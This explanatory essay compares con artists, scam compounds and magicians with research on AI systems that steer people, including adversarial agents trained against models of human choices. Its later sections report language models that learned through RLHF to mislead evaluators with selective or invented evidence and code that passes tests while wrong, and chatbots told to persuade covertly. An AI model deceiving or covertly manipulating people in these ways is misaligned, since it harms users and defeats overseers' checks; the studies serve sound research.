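Stajano and Wilson's seven principles have some independent support. Psychologists at the University of Exeter studied postal and email scams for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, using interviews with victims and a collection of fraudulent letters. They also sent random people a fake scam letter, with an apology in the same envelope. According to Stajano and Wilson, the Exeter findings match four of the principles: social compliance, herd, need and greed, and time. Several of the seven also have close equivalents in Robert Cialdini's list of persuasion techniques used by salespeople. Stajano, in *Understanding the psychology of scam victims*, says that follow-up work revised the principles after comparing them with the Exeter findings and Cialdini's list. The agreement makes it more likely that the pressures are real, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

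### Why some scammers make implausible claims

Unlike the television hustlers, many email fraudsters seem not to try hard to be believable. In the Nigerian scam, a stranger claims to be an official who needs to move millions of dollars out of the country, offers a share to anyone who will help, and then asks for one advance payment after another. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that the scam is so notorious that Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. Yet 51% of the emails in one online collection named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries.

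Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why scammers send absurd emails by the time it takes to deal with replies. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who writes back needs hours of persuasion. Scammers waste that time when someone believes the story for a while and then backs out. An absurd email puts most of these people off at the start.

The expected profit is

N(d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

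where N is the number of people contacted and d is the share who would eventually pay. The true positive rate, t, is the share of those potential payers who reply. The false positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else who replies. G is the net gain from a person who pays, and C is the cost of pursuing a reply that leads nowhere.

Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom one in 10,000 would pay, and gains $2,000 from each payer. A plausible email draws replies from half of the potential payers and 1% of everyone else, while an absurd one draws replies from 30% and 0.05%. These figures are illustrative, although Herley guesses that one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the scam, and uses $20 as an example of the cost.

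| Email | Cost of a wasted reply | People who pay | Wasted replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | $20 | 50 | About 10,000 | Loss of about $100,000 |
| Absurd | $20 | 30 | About 500 | About $50,000 |
| Plausible | $0.20 | 50 | About 10,000 | About $98,000 |
| Absurd | $0.20 | 30 | About 500 | About $60,000 |

At $20 a reply, the plausible email fools more people but loses money. With these numbers, it is the better choice when a wasted reply costs less than about $4.20. So a scammer with very cheap labour has no need to put people off, and does best with the most convincing email possible.

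The model shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but not that scammers tell one for this reason, since the paper's only data are counts of where the emails claimed to come from. Scammers may just copy letters that have worked before. Herley's explanation doesn't require them to understand the arithmetic, though, because a scammer who kept whichever email made more money would end up telling an absurd story too.

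### Screening by conversation

Romance-baiting gangs have cheaper labour, and their opening messages, such as a text apparently sent to the wrong number, are much more plausible. The gangs still filter targets, but only after they reply. According to Gressel and colleagues, operators look for people who seem to have money, judging by their job and lifestyle, and for signs such as loneliness, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They drop people who answer rarely or keep raising doubts. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. This labour is cheap because many of the workers are victims of trafficking, and insiders said that it still cost less than using AI for the whole job.

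Cheap labour means fraudsters don't need to filter targets at the first message. They still need to filter later, because even an unpaid worker can manage only so many conversations at once when each continues daily for weeks.

The cost of attacking people also means that a small number of victims doesn't show that few people are vulnerable. Herley imagines 10,000 kinds of scam, each of which would work on a different one in 10,000 people, so that everyone is vulnerable to one of them. But suppose that a successful attack earns 20 times what a failed one costs, and that a scammer shown one likely victim and one unlikely one can tell which is which 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy would still reach fewer than 1% of the people who would have paid, because finding the rest would cost too much.

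It is also hard for scammers to get better at finding victims. A scammer needs many examples of victims to learn what they have in common, and a rare scam has few. Long runs of failure are also expensive. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 will all fail. At $20 per attempt, the scammer would have lost $20,000 and couldn't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky.

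*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that people who attack internet users for money need either costs that stay low as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to find the right targets. Some people may therefore escape fraud only because nobody finds them worth attacking, so a low rate of fraud is only weak support for the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. Those people could become targets if it became cheaper to match each person with the scam that would work on them.

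### How many people lose money

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in 3 million reports collected by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026), attributes about half of the losses to investment scams. The most common complaints were about impostors, such as people pretending to work for a bank or the government, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses.

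Most victims do not appear in these figures. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates that, allowing for underreporting, they could have lost as much as $195.9 billion.

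The same 4.8% gives a very rough estimate of the number of victims. People filed about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, and 38% of those reporting said they had lost money, according to an FTC press release. That is about a million people. If they were 4.8% of all victims, about 20 million people lost money that year, or roughly one American adult in 13. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because some people file several reports and the FTC also receives reports through companies that the 4.8% figure doesn't cover. A survey of a random sample of adults would be a much better guide than complaints, although it would still miss people who were ashamed to report a loss or hadn't realised they had been defrauded.

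### Who the victims are

*Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (FTC, 2025) shows that Americans aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud in 2024, contrary to the stereotype of the gullible elderly victim. They were much more likely to report a fraud they had spotted in time, and about 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. But when they did lose money, they tended to lose more. The median loss was $900 for people over 60 and $1,650 for people over 80.

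FBI figures for internet crime in 2025 have a similar pattern. Fox News reported that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, more than any other age group, but that people in their 30s and 40s filed more complaints. According to HousingWire, older victims lost an average of $38,500, and more than 12,400 of them lost over $100,000. Older people probably lose more partly because they have more savings.

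Complaint data may exaggerate how well older people avoid losing money to scams. Older people may be more willing to report a scam that failed, especially since the FTC runs an education campaign for them, and less willing to admit to one that worked. About 16% of the reports concerning people over 80 came from someone else, such as a son or daughter, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Relatives may step in only when the loss is large, but it may also be that many of the worst-hit victims would never have reported the fraud themselves.

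Who falls for fraud also depends on the type of fraud, and a person who resists one type might still fall for another. People over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support, but much less likely to report losses to fraudulent online shops.

Experience and caution don't always protect people from fraud. In Las Vegas, a driver who had been robbed by a fake valet before refused to let Wilson park his Cadillac. Wilson complimented him on the car and suggested parking it in front of the restaurant, where Wilson could keep an eye on it. The driver parked it himself, then handed over the keys when Wilson asked for them. In another con, Conran posed as a policeman and gave a barman a pen that supposedly detected counterfeit money. The barman used it to test Clement's three £20 notes, but it was an ordinary marker that wrote in green on any paper,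 so the test couldn't show that the notes were fake.

Some of the costliest frauds exploit people's wish to be careful. FTC (2026) describes scams that begin with a false security alert, often made to look as if it came from a bank, and persuade people to move their money to protect it. Victims often keep moving money until they have none left.

Some people may still be easier to defraud than others. Gangs lose money when they choose targets badly, and they look for lonely, trusting people, which is some evidence that those traits matter. But they also look for people who have money and free time and are willing to answer messages. A victim may have been chosen for any of these reasons and need not be foolish.

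### Large losses and low success rates

Total losses are a poor measure of how often fraud works. Older Americans filed 109,580 reports of losing money in 2024, with losses totaling nearly $2.4 billion. The average loss was about $22,000, but the median was $900. The 5% of reports with losses over $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money. Between 2020 and 2024, older people's reported losses quadrupled while the number of reports with a loss rose by 59%, so most of the growth came from larger losses per report.

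Among people who reported a fraud, the share who had lost money also rose, from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. Scams may have become more convincing, but the figures cover only people who chose to report, and most people who delete a suspicious text don't report it to the government. Nobody knows how many people scammers approached, so we can't use these figures to calculate what share of them lost money.

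That rate must vary widely. In the email example, the profitable message works on 30 people in a million. The fake cash machine took the details of 25 cards in two hours on one street, from people who happened to need cash and had no particular reason to be gullible.

A debater trying to mislead a judge usually has to persuade whichever judge is assigned. The cons on the jeweller, the barmen and the people at the cash machine are therefore a better comparison than mass emails. The hustlers found these victims at work or on the street, and the cons succeeded without thousands of attempts to find the right person, although the hustlers did choose the setting and had prepared a story to fit it.

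## How magicians and fraudsters learn from their audiences

Magicians and con artists usually start with a method that other people have used, change the details, and keep the changes that seem to help. How good the method gets depends on how many versions they can try and how well they can tell which version did better.

### What a magician learns from a show

In a 2025 study of magicians' expertise, Kuhn and colleagues asked 197 magicians, with an average of 26.5 years' experience, how often they used nine kinds of feedback. The most common by a clear margin was watching the audience's reactions, followed by asking a non-magician, asking another magician, and practising in front of a mirror. Fewer filmed themselves or questioned members of the audience, and questionnaires and focus groups were rare. The magicians were fairly content with this, rating their satisfaction at +0.79 on a scale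 from −2 to +2.

For *Expertise among professional magicians*, Rissanen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2014) interviewed 16 leading Finnish magicians, most of whom other magicians had rated highly. The magicians described going over each show in the dressing room or on the drive home. One would ask himself whether the show had been too long and whether he had chosen the right tricks. Another filmed a new illusion at least twice a week to see what wasn't working. Some had an assistant who could watch the audience while they performed.

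Applause is an ambiguous measure of whether a trick fooled the audience. People may clap out of politeness for a trick they saw through, or because the magician was funny, and someone who spotted the palmed coin has little reason to say so. But a live reaction also contains details that a success rate leaves out. If a spectator stares at the hand hiding the coin, the magician learns from a single performance which moment to fix.

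Magicians may learn more about handling people than about fooling them. When Kuhn and colleagues asked what makes a good magician, magicians rated people management and charisma highest, well above technical skill. Non-magicians rated technical skill higher than the magicians did.

### Evidence for the insight hypothesis

According to the insight hypothesis, all this practice gives magicians special knowledge of human cognition. The strongest version of the hypothesis is that a magician can understand a spectator's mind better than a cognitive scientist does.

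The princess card trick is a good example in its favour. A spectator silently chooses one of a few picture cards. The magician takes the cards away, then shows what looks like the same set without the spectator's card. The magician has in fact replaced every card with a similar one, but the spectator checks only for her own. The trick depends on change blindness. A magic book described the trick in 1905, at least 92 years before psychologists wrote about change blindness under that name.

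The trick's inventor had found an exploit that psychology couldn't yet explain. The inventor may not have understood change blindness, or been able to predict that people would also miss a large change in a photograph of a street.

Magicians can also predict how often some methods work. In the placement force, people tend to take the card that is easiest to reach. Before testing it, Kuhn and colleagues surveyed 91 magicians, whose answers suggested that 57% of people would take the target card. In the experiment, 60% did, so the estimate was closer than one that assumed people choose at random. But the 57% is a group figure, so individual magicians may have been much further off, and the force worked less well in later experiments.

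In their second study, Kuhn and colleagues asked the magicians how familiar the public was with 14 secret methods, and compared their answers with those of 87 non-magicians. The groups differed reliably on only two methods: the magicians thought the public was less familiar with invisible thread and memorised cards than the non-magicians did. The difference on memorised cards may be due to a misunderstanding, because magicians use the term for knowing the order of a whole deck, while other people may think of counting cards in a casino. Both groups were giving their opinion of what the public knows, and the survey didn't test whether people understood the methods.

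Magicians were less accurate about people's tastes. They overestimated the popularity of parlour magic, which is performed informally for 50 to 100 people, and underestimated how much people liked stage acts based on sleight of hand.

### Predictions that failed

The third study was about a mind-reading trick. In an earlier experiment, people had watched a magician correctly name the number a volunteer was thinking of. The volunteer could choose from 1 to 4 in one version and from larger ranges in others, up to any number at all. Viewers were almost as impressed by the smallest range as by the largest. The magicians expected larger ranges to impress viewers much more. They underestimated the reaction to 1–4 and 1–10, were about right for 1–100, and overestimated the reaction to all larger ranges.

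Kuhn and colleagues suggest that viewers don't think about the odds because they assume the magician has some technique other than guessing. The comparison may be a little unfair to the magicians, who rated an imaginary trick and could see all six ranges in the same questionnaire, which could have encouraged them to spread out their answers.

In *Challenging Magicians' Intuitive Insights*, Wincza and Kuhn (2025) tested two other common beliefs. One was that a trick is more impressive when it happens in the spectator's hand, and about 200 magicians largely agreed with it. The researchers then performed a trick for 134 people, mostly students, in which two cards changed places. One of the cards was either between a spectator's hands or under a card box. People found the trick no more impossible or amazing when it happened in the hand.

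The results contradicted the other belief, that naming any card feels freer than physically picking one. Both choices were completely free, but people rated their freedom at 78 out of 100 when they named a card and 91 when they picked one from a face-down spread. They also thought the magician was more likely to have influenced the named card.

Even a celebrated magician can be wrong about a trick he invented. Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, was playing with an upturned glass and some balls of paper napkin in a diner. He tilted the glass so that the ball on top fell into one hand, and was so absorbed by its fall that he didn't notice his other hand slipping a second ball under the glass. He concluded that a falling ball would distract an audience too, even if the cups were transparent.

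Rieiro, Martinez-Conde and Macknik (2013), in *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's "Cups and Balls" magic trick*, filmed Teller performing the usual version of the trick and five alternatives. Seven viewers pressed a button whenever they saw a ball go in or come out. With clear cups, they were worse at spotting the secret ball when Teller put the other ball on the table, or tried to drop one that was stuck to the cup, than when the ball fell into his hand. Lifting the ball drew their eyes farthest from the place where the secret ball went in. The researchers suggest that Teller may have noticed mainly the occasions that fitted his idea that the falling ball distracts viewers. The eye-tracking supported part of that idea, because viewers looked away least when there was no ball on top of the cup. However, the sample was very small, and each viewer watched 96 clips while looking for hidden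 balls.

### Knowing that a method works without knowing why

A magician can't learn from a successful show which parts of a trick were necessary. In the criss-cross force, the spectator takes the original top card while believing she cut to it. Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians to rate the factors in its success from 0 to 100. The magicians rated the pause before the spectator takes the card highest, at 82, followed by the distraction during the pause, at 80, and the magician's expertise, at 59. But very few people saw through the force even when the experimenter left out both the pause and the distraction.

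The magicians rated expertise above both the spectator's expectations and the unusual way of handling the cards, although those two are close to the researchers' later explanation. To check, a performer would have to leave out the pause many times, and someone whose trick already works has no reason to do that. Even a performer who tried it would hardly notice a difference if nearly everyone is fooled either way.

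The mistakes about mind-reading and naming a card may have another cause. Magicians know that guessing a number from 10,000 possibilities is harder than guessing one from four, and that influencing which card someone names is harder than influencing which one they pick up. Spectators don't know which methods are available, and may find it easy to believe that a magician can read or influence their thoughts.

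Kuhn and colleagues reject the idea that magicians have special insight into cognition. That seems right if insight means knowing why a method works, but most of magicians' failed predictions were about how impressed or free people feel. Magicians have done better at predicting whether a method will deceive people. Psychologists got some of the same things wrong. Pailhès and Kuhn expected the pause and the distraction to matter, and Wincza and Kuhn expected the trick in the hand to be stronger. Both pairs learned from their experiments that they were wrong.

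A performer who doesn't know why a method works can't tell which details to keep when conditions change. But as long as conditions stay the same, the performer's ignorance doesn't protect the audience.

### Books, mentors and secrets

Rensink and Kuhn note that there are few formal magic schools and that magicians learn largely through informal relationships between masters and students. The 16 Finnish magicians interviewed by Rissanen and colleagues first encountered magic at about age seven, began serious practice at about 13 and turned professional at about 24. Three-quarters had a mentor, and the group named 127 people who had influenced their careers. They also learned from books, videos, clubs and workshops.

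Many of the magicians interviewed regarded "stealing" tricks or routines, which copyright doesn't protect, as unethical. Magicians commonly borrow an effect from a colleague and work out a new method for it, so several people may develop different ways of producing the same effect. Developing a trick can take a long time. One interviewee said that the Spanish magician Juan Tamariz had recently finished two tricks he had begun more than 30 years earlier.

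Magicians keep their methods secret from audiences so that the methods stay useful, and they share advanced material only with newcomers who have earned their trust. But secrecy also limits how many people can test a method and find its faults. Books and mentors usually pass on a procedure and some advice, but not how often each version failed. The advice to pause during the criss-cross force could survive for generations this way, because students who follow it will find that the trick works.

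Advice from other magicians can also mislead. Magicians are much harder to fool than the public, so performers who want to impress them use more difficult and technical methods, which may not deceive an ordinary audience any better. The internet has made it much easier to learn a sleight by watching it, but it has also exposed more methods to the public.

### Scripts and quotas in scam compounds

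Scam compounds learn in a more centralised way. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, was instructed to make each target fall in love with him within four days. According to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026), such operations in Southeast Asia take about $10 billion a year from Americans.

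The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described businesses with personnel departments, formal training and strict quotas. Workers who missed their quotas faced violence. They had detailed playbooks for keeping up a persona and answering objections. One trafficked worker said they only had to copy and paste the scripts, although they also had lessons in giving targets "emotional value" and in the Enneagram, a system of personality types. With this training, someone without experience could start quickly, and the scam depended less on their charm.

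In scam compounds, team leaders and managers refine the scripts and can give an improved version to hundreds of workers at once, whereas a magician may keep a discovery secret for years. Some compounds have also begun to collect the AI chatbot prompts that work best, such as one for translating a message in a warm tone, and managers hand these out to the staff.

The same approach can spread between compounds. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* traces how Chinese-speaking scam syndicates expanded across 45 countries between 2010 and 2026.

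Money is a clearer measure of success than applause, which may only be polite, but it takes longer to arrive. A victim may pay months after the first text, and more than one operator may have written to them by then, so it is hard to know which message persuaded them. Managers can instead look at earlier signs, such as whether the target replies, describes their job or moves to an encrypted app. These signs appear within days but can be misleading, because a message that gets more replies may be attracting people who have no money.

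The people holding the conversations also have little reason to help their managers learn. A trafficked worker gains nothing from inventing a better script, and one who fears a beating may exaggerate how well a conversation is going. There is little evidence on how carefully managers compare scripts, and they could easily mistake a lucky month for a better script.

### How many attempts it takes to find a small improvement

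Suppose a trick works on 50% of people, and a new version would work on 55%. The number of trials of each version needed to tell them apart is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The 7.85 comes from two common conventions, which Pailhès and Kuhn also used to plan their experiments. If the versions are really equal, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time (the significance level). If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). With rates of 50% and 55%, the answer is about 1,560 trials of each version, or 3,120 in all.

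The table compares a magician who gives 20 performances a week and tries the trick on one person at each with a service that holds a million conversations a day. In every comparison, the old version works on 50% of people.

| New version works on | Trials of each version | Magician | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55 | 5 to 6 weeks | 10 seconds |
| 60% | 385 | 9 months | 1 minute |
| 55% | 1,560 | 3 years | Under 5 minutes |
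| 51% | 39,200 | 75 years | Under 2 hours |

Magicians learn less from a bigger audience than they might expect. Three hundred people in a theatre see the same performance and hear each other gasp or laugh, so their reactions aren't 300 independent trials.

The magician can therefore find big improvements quickly but has almost no chance of confirming small ones. This may be why a basic method can be excellent while the advice around it includes steps that do nothing.

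But magicians can improve without being certain which version is better. Someone who tries each version 50 times, which takes five weeks, and keeps whichever did better will pick the 55% version about 69% of the time. Over many choices by many magicians, the good changes should outnumber the bad ones. Magicians have had centuries to do this, but at such a slow pace they probably haven't found every small improvement.

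Rare successes are much harder to learn from. Suppose that 1% of targets pay a scammer, and a better script would raise this to 1.1%. Detecting the difference would take about 163,000 conversations with each script. In the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues studied, about 260 people did the early work of finding targets and building trust. If each of them started 20 new conversations a day, which is only a guess, the comparison would take about two months, plus the time to see who paid.

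The service could start the same number of conversations in about eight hours. It would still have to wait for the payments, so its advantage is greatest with results that come quickly, such as a reply, a click or a verdict. While it waits for slower results, it can test other changes on other people.

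## What AI systems and automated search have achieved against people

A service that holds a million conversations a day can test small changes quickly, but it needs many people to test them on. Researchers have found a way to use far fewer. They record how a few hundred people behave, train a neural network to predict those people's choices, and then train a second program by having it interact with the network. The second program completes hundreds of thousands of training steps before it interacts with a real person.

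### Practising on a model of a person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such programs for three simple games. For each game, they first collected data from people whom nobody was trying to steer. They used it to train a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far, to predict each player's next choice. They then froze this model and trained an "adversary" against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary tried different moves, and training made the moves that scored well more likely. The trained adversary then played new people recruited online. In two of the games, the network updated its summary after each choice a person made, and the adversary used that summary to pick its next move.

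In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares. After each choice, they saw the result only for the square they had picked, either a smiling face, worth a cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to steer them toward a target square by deciding before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. People picked the target square 70% of the time.

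Simulated games show how the adversary steered players toward the target square. It placed rewards there when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square in the round when they went back.

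A player who keeps choosing the target is being reasonable, because that square has paid more often when they tried it. The adversary chose which evidence people saw, as Furey's gang did with Norfleet, but it never cheated on a payment.

The go/no-go game tested self-control. People had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could choose only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the player. It spread them through the game but put more near the end, when people make more mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result may not apply to the least attentive players.

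In the third game, which tested trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible learned to use the convincer without being programmed with the history of fraud. It repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments.

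The researchers also trained a version to equalize the two sides' earnings. If a person invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the tripled sum, which left each side with 20.

| Game | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for even choices |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
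| Trust, adversary maximises its earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than random repayments would |
| Trust, adversary equalises earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

The adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the model of human players, which chose the target 76% of the time in the game with two squares. The adversary had still learned something specific to people. It got a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time, and an adversary trained on Q-learning got the model of human players to choose it only 58% of the time.

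The model's predictions may be poor because an adversary tends to push players into situations that never came up in the original data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small partly for this reason. The games were also far simpler than a conversation, and the adversary controlled nearly everything that happened in them.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) applied a similar method to people in a position more like a judge's. Participants made decisions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact had counted towards it. The researchers trained a model on 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people per task, and it correctly predicted 65% to 79% of people's decisions.

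The researchers then used the model to change the explanations, but not the recommendations, in ways meant to bias people against a particular group. People made less fair decisions than they did with standard explanations, and generally noticed nothing wrong. When the researchers used the same method to help people, decisions improved in most of the tasks. This suggests that a rough model of human judgment, built from about a thousand decisions, can be good enough to influence that judgment.

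### Computer-designed tricks and illusions

Computers have also helped to design magic tricks. In a type of puzzle popular since the late 19th century, rearranging a picture makes one of the objects in it disappear. Its parts are spread among the other objects, making each slightly longer. In *Magic in the machine*, Williams and McOwan (2014) had a computer design a jigsaw that works this way.

Researchers first measured how much a set of rectangles could grow before people noticed. The threshold was 9.5% when the rectangles pointed in mixed directions before and after the change, but 21.1% when they went from vertical to horizontal, because vertical lines look longer. A genetic algorithm, which varies a set of designs and keeps the best, then searched for a jigsaw that stayed within these limits and could be assembled in two ways. In about two minutes it designed an eight-piece puzzle in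 which 12 magic "spells" become ten when the pieces are rearranged. Viewers liked the trick about as much as filmed classic tricks when it came with a story. A London magic shop sold all 30 copies.

People supplied the principle and the measurements, and the computer solved the geometry. Similarly, a program described in *The magic words* suggests themed sets of words for a trick, and the human designer chooses and adjusts them.

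Programs have had less success with illusions. Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, used a network trained to predict the next video frame. When shown Rotating Snakes, a still picture that seems to turn, the network predicts rotation. The researchers had a program evolve patterns that made the network predict motion, and later showed some of them to 293 people. Most people saw some movement in the best black-and-white patterns, which scored higher than one well-known human-made illusion. But Rotating Snakes was far stronger than any of them, and most people saw no movement in the colour patterns.

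This search was limited by how accurately its network modeled human viewers. The network predicted motion in some patterns that look still to people, so the researchers had to adjust the scoring by trial and error. Image-recognition networks also differ from human viewers. Programs can calculate small changes to a picture that make a network misidentify it. According to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, these changes also influence people, but far less than they affect machines.

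A network can also lack the weakness that a trick depends on. Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues (2019), in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception*, trained a network to mark where the coins were in a magician's tricks. When a coin was hidden, they taught the network to mark where a human viewer thought the coin was. Two of the five main tricks fooled both people and the network, and three fooled only people. In one of those three, people miss a coin in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The network analyses every part of every frame, so a program that practised on it would never discover misdirection.

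### Training on human approval

Developers of AI systems run a similar search without meaning to deceive anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system is trained to score well on a reward model that predicts people's preferences, and training can find any blind spots the reward model shares with people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained language models on three reward signals and had people judge 250 outputs for each task from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes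 for each.

In all three cases, people approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
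| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Rose by 18.3 points |

With the first reward signal, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle fallacies. Their programs became harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators ran.

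A detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

The time limits probably made people easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few people could have read one properly in three minutes. The study's design also contributed to the programming result. Evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward matched real judgments fairly well, but it also aimed the training at a known weakness. The result based on general chatbot preferences is harder to dismiss, because that training signal wasn't designed around these evaluators or this task. However, the models were small, and the study doesn't show how often current commercial systems mislead people this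 way.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Current models can also steer people without being specially trained to do so. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books each chose a book to receive, using either a search page or one of five AI models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot just listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people, 61.2% chose one.

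Fewer than a quarter of the persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. Another group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically reliable drop. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced its success rate to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people noticed a bias. Magicians face the same trade-off between success and secrecy with the riffle force.

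Most of these people didn't care much about their book, since more than 60% in every group took a dollar instead when the researchers offered it. A choice between unfamiliar books is easy to influence, as is a choice between four face-down cards. People who had been persuaded kept their book about as often as the others, so they didn't seem to value it less. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points after the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

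### AI against skilled persuaders

A good salesperson might also have sold many sponsored books, so it helps to compare AI with skilled people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

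The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had a lot of help. They chose the issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win £1,000, and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The researchers told the AI models to focus on giving information, which Hackenburg and other colleagues had earlier found most effective.

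| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. In the first experiment, the AI led the same debaters, who had not yet been coached, by 6.0 points. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

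The coaching gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement could easily have been due to chance.

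Limiting the AI worked better. The debaters had been writing about 54 words per message and taking 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

### What the extra words did

At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

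Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so AI can persuade without being dishonest. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, training a system only to persuade would not reward it for checking its facts. Training would favour adding another claim even after the system had run out of true ones.

The experiment doesn't settle why more claims help. Each claim might add a little persuasive effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or have less time to think of objections when messages are long and fast. The limit changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

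### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 human canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The canvassers may have been less used to typing than to talking.

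Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the human conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

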